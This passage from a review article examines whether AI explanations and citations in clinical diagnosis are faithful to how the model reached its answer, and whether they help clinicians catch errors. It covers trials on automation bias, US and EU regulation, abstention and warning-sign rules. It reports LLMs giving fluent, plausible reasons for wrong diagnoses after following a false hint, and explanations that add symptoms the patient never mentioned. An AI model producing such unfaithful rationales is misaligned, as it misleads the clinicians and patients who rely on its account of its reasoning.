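All of these tests used multiple-choice exam questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. The review says the field lacks a faithfulness test that uses free text and follows a case over time. It also notes that a checklist can confirm that a model stated the right reasons, but not that those reasons caused the answer.

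### Cited sources

Some chatbots link to medical websites or papers in their answers. A citation, unlike a written rationale alone, gives the reader something outside the model to check. The reader can see whether the source exists, is trustworthy and supports the sentence next to it. A source can exist and still be untrustworthy. For example, a chatbot could have cited real web pages about bixonimania, an invented eye condition.

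Even a relevant, reliable source may not have influenced the diagnosis. *CLIN-LLM*, for example, retrieves evidence after it predicts the diagnosis, so the evidence can inform the treatment recommendation but not the diagnosis. A general-purpose chatbot can likewise reach an answer before searching for pages that support it.

A developer could test whether a cited document influenced a diagnosis by removing it, or replacing it with one that contradicts it, and asking again. If the diagnosis never changes, the citation may still help a reader check the answer, but it doesn't explain how the model reached it. Removal alone isn't conclusive, because the model may have learned the same facts in training. The studies by Matton, Afolabi and Bolla examined the models' own reasons, not citations, so their percentages don't show how often a cited source influences a diagnosis.

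## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

When a program's diagnosis is wrong, an explanation may help a doctor notice the mistake, or it may make the mistake more convincing. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists have argued for years about which effect is stronger, and several research teams have now tested this with clinicians.

### The case for explanations

The main argument for explanations is that clinicians can catch a program's errors only if they can see its reasons. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, reviews this and several other arguments. One is that a doctor who is accountable for a decision needs a better reason for it than the program's output. Another is informed consent, since a patient who agrees to a treatment usually wants to know why the doctor suspects the disease. A doctor may also learn from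 an explanation that they had overlooked a symptom, and a developer may discover a flaw in the training data.

Hildt also describes a system that gave no explanations. In Copenhagen, software transcribed emergency calls live and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it had identified more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial with live calls, dispatchers who received the alerts didn't identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't receive them. They seem to have ignored many of the alerts, perhaps because they couldn't tell which were right. Nobody studied their reasons, though, and the software's many false alarms could explain this just as well.

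### The case for testing instead

Opponents reply that doctors already rely on many things they can't explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He argues that when medical knowledge is incomplete, verifying a system's accuracy can matter more than being able to explain its results.

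Marzyeh Ghassemi, who led the MIT experiments on patients' wording, reaches a similar conclusion with Oakden-Rayner and Beam in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). They doubt that current methods can explain a decision about an individual patient well enough to be useful. They want developers to test their models thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, and they oppose requiring explanations.

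Explanations can also falsely reassure doctors. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues warn against explanations that a second program produces after the model's decision. Doctors may learn little about the model from these explanations but think they understand it. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

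*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a case that supports the argument for testing. Hundreds of US hospitals were using a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before any independent researchers had evaluated it. When a team tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Explaining each alert would have done little to reveal this, because a doctor sees one patient at a time and gets no alert, and so no explanation, for the patients the model misses.

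But testing gives an average, and a doctor has to decide about one patient. A test score of 95% doesn't show which patients the classifier gets wrong. The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect, because aspirin is the same drug in every hospital, whereas a classifier's precision falls where the disease is rarer, as in the dengue example. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help users predict how a model will behave, make clinicians more accurate when they work with it, and help them justify their decisions.

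Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) suggest in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that a less accurate system could do patients more good than the most accurate one if doctors understood it better and so used it better. Some evidence suggests that accuracy alone isn't enough to improve doctors' diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The model alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. The results are consistent with an effect of access anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The trial doesn't show whether a more understandable model would have helped more.

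Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand directly, rather than black boxes that need separate explanations. She says these models are often just as accurate. In her view, a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the black box could replace it.

Ahmed's results support Rudin, since the word-counting models, whose weights anyone can read, did at least as well as the far larger model. But word-counting models handle negation badly, and in Apartsin and Aperstein's test, rambling messages hurt naive Bayes more than most of the language models. No one can read an LLM's billions of parameters as a list of reasons, so Rudin's solution is realistic for a classifier with a fixed list of diseases, but not yet for a chatbot that answers freely.

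Blackman (2025) reviews both sides and finds the case against unexplained software compelling when the software acts on its own, but not for medical AI in general. This distinction makes sense if clinicians can catch the software's errors, which depends on how they behave when it is wrong.

### How readily clinicians follow wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, even against contrary evidence. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

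| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The software made far more errors than real products do, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But clinicians make similar mistakes in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the patient received unnecessary drugs.

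Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. In triage, a nurse might read a message less carefully because the software hasn't marked it as urgent. Highlighted words help little here because they draw attention to what the program noticed.

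People defer to other people as well as to machines. The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

Training doesn't reliably prevent clinicians from relying too much on AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

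| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Only three of the six cases contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors cut the accuracy of the top diagnosis by nearly 29 percentage points in the cases that contained them. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

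All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group without AI, and every physician could see the same kind of advice. It therefore shows that wrong advice misleads even trained physicians, but not whether an explanation makes them more or less likely to be misled.

### Two ways to improve a decision

An explanation can make a clinician more accurate by persuading them to accept correct advice or by helping them reject wrong advice. Only the second counts as catching an error, and a single overall accuracy figure can't separate the two.

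Consider only the cases in which either the clinician or the software, but not both, is right at first. Let q be the share of these in which the software is right, u the share of its correct advice that the clinician adopts, and v the share of its wrong advice that the clinician adopts. The clinician's final accuracy on these cases is

$$A = q\,u + (1-q)(1-v)$$

If an explanation changes u by Δu and v by Δv, it improves accuracy when

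$$q\,\Delta u > (1-q)\,\Delta v$$

An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive leads clinicians to accept more of the software's wrong advice as well as more of its correct advice. They catch fewer errors as a result, but their average diagnostic accuracy still improves if the software is accurate and gets worse only if the software is poor.

Published results are mixed. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 looked at explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. In 38 of those 53, some explanations made the software easier to interpret or diagnoses more accurate. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led users to rely on the software too much. At least seven studies must have found both, since the two counts add up to 60.

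### Explanations of X-rays

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the best-known experiment, which used images and appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with their chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All of them saw an AI model's predictions, and half also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

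The researchers deliberately biased some of the predictions. For example, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Without any AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points:

| Predictions | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

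The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased predictions (the table's figures are rounded). This could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A small benefit is possible, but the heatmaps clearly didn't make up for the biased predictions.

The heatmaps showed the flaw but did not help clinicians catch it. For patients over 80, the heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

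Text explanations should be easier to interpret than heatmaps. A heatmap marks the areas of an image that influenced the model, but a clinician has to work out that a bright patch means "old bones". Highlighted words such as "silvery scales" don't need that interpretation. But the reader still has to recognise irrelevant evidence and then discount the diagnosis, which the Michigan clinicians often failed to do. A dermatologist who sees "winter" highlighted in a message classified as psoriasis might also accept the diagnosis, especially if psoriasis already seemed likely. The Michigan experiment used no text explanations, so it can't show how often this would happen.

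AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports more encouraging results from another X-ray experiment, in which physicians were more accurate when the advice came with a mark on the part of the image that had determined it. All the advice was correct, so the experiment did not test whether the marks help physicians catch errors.

#### Written explanations are more persuasive

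Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations in *Fool Me Once?*. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to read 80 chest X-rays each. The software suggested one finding per X-ray and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. A model trained on radiologists' reports generated the written explanations.

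Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. But when the software was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with only a written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the software was right but its explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with the written explanation than with the heatmap. Written explanations made participants agree with the software more often, whether or not they should have. They agreed 67.3% of the time with written explanations and 63.8% on average otherwise.

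Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Good explanations of wrong advice were particularly harmful. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a good written explanation than when it came with none. Combining text with a heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when the quality of the explanation matched the advice. A match meant a good explanation for a correct finding or a poor one for a wrong finding.

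A clinician can use a poor explanation as a warning, but this helps less with LLMs that explain a diagnosis from symptoms, because they can give fluent and medically correct reasons for a wrong diagnosis. In tests by Afolabi and colleagues, models did this after following a false hint.

Participants also preferred written explanations and ranked heatmaps last. They thought the software with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the software with text, although the same model made the predictions for both. A hospital that selects an explanation format based on its doctors' preferences could therefore choose the one that misleads them most.

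Explanations also slowed participants down. They spent 36.0 seconds on an image with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. For someone who reviews 100 cases a day, text explanations would add about 11 minutes. They did not improve overall accuracy in this experiment, though 11 minutes would be a small amount of time to spend if it caught a serious error.

### Reasons written by an LLM

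Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, studied a task closer to diagnosing patients from their symptoms. They gave GPT-3.5 patients' complaints, as doctors had entered them in Russian medical records, and asked it to explain why the complaints fitted a given diagnosis. Three experienced doctors judged whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis. They judged about 500 cases with the explanation and later nearly all of them again without it.

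| | Accepted only with the explanation | Accepted only without it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 38 | 11 |
| Doctor 2 | 39 | 17 |
| Doctor 3 | 48 | 7 |

The explanations made all three doctors more likely to accept the diagnosis. Some of the changes in their answers were probably noise, because doctors don't always give the same answer twice. When Umerenkov and colleagues repeated 131 cases with a new explanation of the same diagnosis, the doctors changed their minds in 2–7% of them. In the main comparison, they changed their minds in 10–12% of cases, mostly towards accepting the diagnosis.

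But this doesn't mean the explanations misled them. The diagnoses in this comparison came from the patients' own doctors, who had more information than the complaints alone, so many were probably right. An explanation may have helped a reader see a connection they had missed. The experiment measured agreement, and nobody checked whether the additional agreement was correct.

In a later stage, a classifier trained on complaints supplied the diagnoses. It matched the recorded diagnosis in only 131 of 500 cases, yet the three doctors accepted 89–97% of its answers when they read them with an explanation. A diagnosis only had to be a "valid hypothesis", which is an easy standard to meet because several diseases can fit the same complaint. Still, the explanations came from GPT-3.5, which had been instructed to argue for whichever diagnosis it received.

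The doctors also had trouble finding errors in the explanations. At least two of the three flagged an error in 5% of the explanations of recorded diagnoses, and at least one did so in 30%. One of the researchers, who had medical training, then examined 40 of the flagged explanations more closely and found that 24 included symptoms the patient hadn't mentioned, twice as many as the doctors had noted in their comments. Someone without medical skill could find these errors by comparing the explanation with the patient's complaints.

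#### The strongest result in favour

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the most favorable result for explanations so far. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of four groups and gave each radiologist 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4 as a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

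| Format | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Gave the model's diagnosis when it was right | Gave it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (80% for the whole list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct.)

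The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the group with short answers, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Some of this difference may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case out of 20 right when asked to reason step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning. But when they kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant (94.0% against 89.6%). This comparison left out the cases in which the advice made the most difference, so it could have missed a real effect.

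Spitzer and colleagues think the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise its mistakes. That is true compared with the list of five diagnoses, but not compared with the short answer. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25–31% of the time with a short answer. The gain from the reasoning seems to have come from radiologists accepting more of the correct advice. The results contain no clear sign that the reasoning helped anyone catch an error, although a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed because each format included only four or five wrong diagnoses.

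The ranked list did surprisingly badly. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in at least 63% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. A symptom classifier with a fixed set of labels carries the same risk. Showing its top three diagnoses gives a doctor more to consider, but may also make it harder to think of eczema when eczema isn't one of the labels.

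### When a citation seems to support the answer

A cited source gives a clinician something to check outside the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) tested how physicians use citations. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. After each answer, they saw an LLM's answer (from Llama-4 Scout) with passages from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported the LLM's answer, and could then change their own.

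The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with the LLM. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and only one got worse. No group reconsidered its answers without the LLM, so some of the gain might have come simply from thinking about the questions again.

The physicians' ratings of the citations were closely related to whether they followed the advice:

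| Physician's view of the citations | Model right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | Model wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the model | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the model was wrong and the citations looked unconvincing, physicians almost always kept their own right answer. When at least one citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases. (Together with the two in the bottom row, that makes 17 of the 23 spoiled answers. In the other six, the model was right too.)

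Physicians had reason to use citations this way. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting citation, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. In the formula above, perceived support was associated with a rise of 43 points in u and 57 points in v. If the citations caused both rises, they would improve average accuracy as long as the model was right in more than 57% of these disagreements, and it was right in 171 of 219 (78%). They would also make the remaining errors harder to catch.

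The physicians were also too sceptical at times. Even when no citation seemed to support the model's answer, the model was right in 50 of these disagreements and the physician in 25. Someone who had copied every answer from the model would have scored about 87.5%, higher than the physicians did with its help. This isn't a good argument for copying in practice, because Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which the software rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, fewer than half of the dermatology questions they had collected.

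It is also uncertain whether the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. The researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing, and the physicians rated them after seeing the model's answer. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been readier both to find a passage convincing and to switch. The study had no group that saw the answer without citations, and the most worrying figure comes from 23 decisions. The difference between 92% and 35% is too large to dismiss, but measuring the effect would require an experiment that assigns good and bad citations at random.

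### When checking is easier than diagnosing

An explanation is most likely to help a doctor catch an error when checking it takes less effort than making the diagnosis unaided. If a program diagnoses psoriasis because the patient has silvery scales on the elbows, the doctor can look for them in a few seconds. But if it gives three paragraphs on why a patient's tiredness is probably due to an underactive thyroid, the doctor has to consider the other causes of tiredness to judge the argument, which is nearly as much work as making the diagnosis.

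Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI has helped more in some tasks than in others. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening. A radiologist can look at a spot that software marks on a mammogram, but checking GPT-4's diagnosis of a complicated case, as in the trial by Goh and colleagues, takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis because neither trial tested it, but it fits a finding in the 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

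Making an explanation easy to check isn't enough, though. The doctors in Umerenkov's study could have found every invented symptom by rereading the complaint, but they missed many. Physicians can also check the wrong thing. They can quickly see that a cited passage is about the right disease, but need longer to decide whether it proves that this patient has the disease. Chanda and colleagues think their physicians often failed to distinguish between a relevant passage and proof.

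These experiments may underestimate how much explanations help. The participants worked from written cases and stored images, so they couldn't examine patients or ask them questions. A doctor with the patient in the room can do both, and can use an explanation that names the decisive symptom to choose what to examine first. None of the experiments tested this use of explanations. A nurse who sorts typed messages is in much the same position as the participants, unless the nurse calls the patient back.

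A clinician can also confirm every reason in an explanation and still miss the error. Suppose a program labels a severe headache as migraine and gives the headache, nausea and sensitivity to light as its reasons. A nurse can confirm all three in the patient's message. But if the patient left out that the headache began suddenly, as one participant in the Oxford trial did, the explanation won't include that warning sign either.

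## Legal requirements and safeguards for clinical use

US and EU law both rely on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes, so many of the rules concern what a clinician must be able to see and understand. In experiments, however, clinicians often follow wrong advice. None of the rules clearly requires an explanation to reflect accurately how the model reached its diagnosis, so a hospital also needs safeguards that work even when the explanation is wrong.

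### Which software US law exempts

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing patients is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. But the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
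- It gives or supports recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance reissued with a small correction on 29 January. A program that reads typed symptoms and advises doctors meets the conditions on images, sensors and the type of information. A classifier that prints a single label may not meet the condition on recommendations, because the FDA wants exempt software to offer options and leave the judgement to the clinician. A ranked list of diagnoses is acceptable.

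The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one answer, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In one of its examples, a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The FDA gives no threshold for "highly improbable", and a classifier's own percentages would be a poor guide because they are often too high.

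The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition about independent review by telling clinicians what the software is for, what information it uses, how they built and tested it, and on which patients. For each patient, the software should also point out any relevant information that is missing or unexpected. Developers can choose another approach if it lets clinicians review the basis for the advice.

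Software for urgent decisions can't qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations are. The FDA reasons that clinicians won't have time to review them and that time pressure makes automation bias worse. The FDA used to count urgency against software under the condition about recommendations too, but it now does so only under the condition about independent review, according to its presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). This change makes little practical difference because software has to meet all four conditions. A program that suggests causes of a rash to a dermatologist may therefore be exempt, but one that shows a nurse which patient messages require an ambulance probably isn't.

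The exemption doesn't cover software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers, which the FDA considers a device. The written law is therefore strictest for the users least able to check the advice. But under separate policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some kinds of device software, so companies can sell a symptom checker that the agency hasn't reviewed.

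Whether software is a medical device also depends on what its maker intends it for. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment may therefore matter legally, although the company's advertising weakens that statement.

### What EU law requires, and when

According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, whether the user is a doctor or a patient. The EU has no general exemption for advice that a clinician can check. An independent body generally has to assess software meant for diagnosis before its maker can sell it.

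The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs a third-party assessment. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes patient triage in emergency healthcare.

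Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

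The original Act would have applied in full by 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, set the later dates. It also lets the Commission limit AI Act duties for medical devices where device law already gives equal protection, so some duties could be reduced before they start. The amendment also weakened the rule on staff training, so organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's learning about it but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

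Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 13 will require systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since wrong advice misled even the specially trained physicians in the trial in Pakistan.

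*Article 86* gives patients a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc interprets this exception as referring mainly to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

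Article 86 gives this right only for the uses listed in Annex III. Someone who waited for hours in an emergency department because triage software gave them low priority could ask why. A patient misdiagnosed by a dermatologist who used a classifier couldn't use Article 86, because Annex III doesn't include ordinary diagnosis. Someone who stayed at home on a chatbot's advice probably couldn't either, because no organisation made a decision about them. The Commission's timeline doesn't list Article 86 separately, so it is unclear whether patients can use it before December 2027.

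### Faithful or merely intelligible

A hospital could meet any of these requirements with an explanation that makes sense to its readers but doesn't reflect what the model used. The wording comes closer to requiring faithfulness in some places than in others:

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they must be able to do | How close it comes to requiring faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Clinicians | Review the basis for the advice | Fairly close, since the FDA expects them to see what influenced it |
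| Article 13 | Organisations using the system | Interpret and use the output | Not close |
| Article 14 | People overseeing the system | Interpret the output "correctly" and overrule it | Arguable |
| Article 86 | Affected patients | Understand the system's role and the decision | Not close, since it concerns the organisation's decision |

In one of the FDA's examples, software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram doesn't qualify for the exemption, partly because clinicians can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendation. Only an explanation that is faithful to the model could identify those variables correctly.

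The FDA doesn't recommend any test that would reveal whether an explanation is false. It suggests usability testing in some cases, which can show whether clinicians understand an explanation but not whether it is true. The word "basis" is also ambiguous. It could mean the medical evidence for the advice, in which case a guideline that supports a diagnosis of psoriasis would be enough even if the model never used it. If it means what the model relied on, few LLMs could qualify based on their written reasons, which can leave out facts that changed the answer.

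A nurse can also interpret an output "correctly", as Article 14 requires, without knowing which of the patient's words produced it. For "migraine, 70%", the nurse can rely on knowing how often such answers are right. A hospital can truthfully answer a patient's request for an explanation under Article 86 by saying that the software rated the case as non-urgent and that a nurse agreed because the patient's breathing was normal. This answer explains the nurse's decision but not why the software gave that rating.

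On the most reasonable reading, the law requires intelligible explanations and at most implies that they should be faithful, though a court or regulator could interpret it more strictly.

### Declining to answer

*Abstention* means that a program gives no diagnosis when its confidence is too low and passes the message to a person. A higher cutoff prevents more errors but leaves more work for staff. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages and the program would get 116 of them wrong, mostly when its confidence is low (all the figures are invented):

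| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Messages answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Passed to a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 | 116 | 11.6% | 0 |
| 60% | 920 | 68 | 7.4% | 80 |
| 80% | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 200 |
| 95% | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 400 |

With a cutoff of 60%, the nurse reads 80 messages and prevents 48 errors. Raising the cutoff from 80% to 95% gives the nurse another 200 messages to read but prevents only 20 more errors, because the program would have answered the other 180 correctly.

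The best cutoff depends on what errors and referrals cost. Let p be the probability that the program's answer is right, C_E the harm done by a wrong answer and C_R the cost of a referral. Answering does an average harm of (1 − p)C_E, so the program should refer the patient if

$$p < 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_E}$$

The cutoff is 80% if an error is 5 times as bad as a referral, and 95% if it is 20 times as bad. This assumes the nurse is always right, so a realistic cutoff would be somewhat lower. It also treats all errors as equally bad. A program that can't distinguish psoriasis from impetigo can still safely recommend an ordinary appointment, so for triage it makes more sense to abstain when the right level of care is uncertain.

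Abstention doesn't prevent errors that the program makes with high confidence, which may include misdiagnoses of illnesses missing from its list. LLMs also often give an answer when they lack the knowledge to do so, and Ren and colleagues found that none of the existing methods they compared for estimating confidence was consistently reliable.

The extra waiting may also affect some groups of patients more than others. For example, if a program is less confident about messages in Nigerian Pidgin, more of the patients who write in it will have to wait for a nurse. If nobody is on duty at night, the program has to tell patients where else to go, because a patient with an emergency could take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

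### Asking before answering

Low confidence sometimes means that the patient has left out a decisive fact, and then a question is more useful than a referral. Take the 1,000 patients with a severe headache, 50 of whom have a brain haemorrhage. Suppose the program asks whether the pain began suddenly, and that 90% of the patients with a haemorrhage and 10% of the others say yes (again, invented figures):

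| Answer | Patients | With a haemorrhage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| No | 860 | 5 | 0.6% |

Sending only the 140 to hospital misses 5 haemorrhages and causes 95 needless visits. If a missed haemorrhage is 99 times as bad as a needless visit, as before, the total harm is equivalent to 590 needless visits, compared with 950 for sending everyone.

The benefit disappears quickly if patients answer wrongly. If only 80% of those with a haemorrhage said yes, the program would miss 10 of them and cause 1,085 units of harm, more than if it had sent everyone to hospital without asking. This is a real danger because even the physicians who played patients in the Swedish test sometimes got the symptoms wrong.

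The best evidence for asking questions comes from the SymptomAI study, in which the chatbots that interviewed the user were more accurate. The interview takes time, though, and some people will give up before the end, so a program should first ask about signs that someone needs to go to hospital immediately.

### Fixed rules for warning signs

A rule that applies whatever the model predicts, such as having a nurse review every message about chest pain, works even if the model is overconfident or heart attack isn't one of its labels.

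Rules that search free text for keywords handle synonyms and negation as badly as word counting does. A search for "chest pain" misses "it feels like someone is sitting on my chest". Asking every patient directly about a short list of warning signs avoids both problems, though it makes the conversation longer.

The Swedish symptom checker did well with fixed rules, but its 24-hour limit for very thirsty children shows that such rules can also create risks. A bad rule gives the same bad advice to everyone it applies to, whereas an LLM might make an error in one conversation and not in the next.

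Strict rules also send more people to hospital who don't need to go. In the US, adding an alert for life-threatening conditions to an exempt program could also bring at least that part of it under device regulation, because the FDA counts software as a device if it detects such a condition and alerts a clinician. The law could thus discourage developers, particularly small companies, from adding a sensible safeguard, although avoiding regulation isn't a good reason to leave it out.

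### Recording the clinician's own diagnosis first

A clinician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the software's advice can't anchor on that advice, and has to notice any disagreement. Psychologists call this kind of design a *cognitive forcing function*. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs significantly reduced overreliance on AI without making people less accurate. But Buçinca's team recruited participants online and didn't study doctors diagnosing patients.

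The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues is closer to clinical practice and less encouraging. The physicians answered each question before they saw the LLM's answer, but they often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the LLM's wrong one. Answering first didn't prevent these errors, and the study can't show whether it helped at all, because no physicians saw the LLM's answer first.

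Karraz and Shahin describe a further gap, which they call "AI Omission Trust". Clinicians may treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe. In their thought experiment, a radiologist has to record an independent opinion before viewing anything the software has flagged. The software finds 95% of lung nodules. It does not flag the other 5%, so the radiologist records no opinion on them and may look less carefully.

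They conclude that forcing functions can't help here, because there is no recommendation to question. This seems too strong. A hospital could require an opinion on every X-ray before anyone sees the software's result, flagged or not. For typed messages, a nurse would have to judge how urgent each one is before seeing the software's rating. This would cover the messages the software doesn't flag, but it would also cancel most of the time saved. If a clinic gets 200 messages a day and each takes one minute to judge, the nurse needs three hours and 20 minutes. Judging only a random sample would take less time and show how often the nurse and the software disagree, but it would protect only the patients in the sample.

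### Warning lights for doubtful advice

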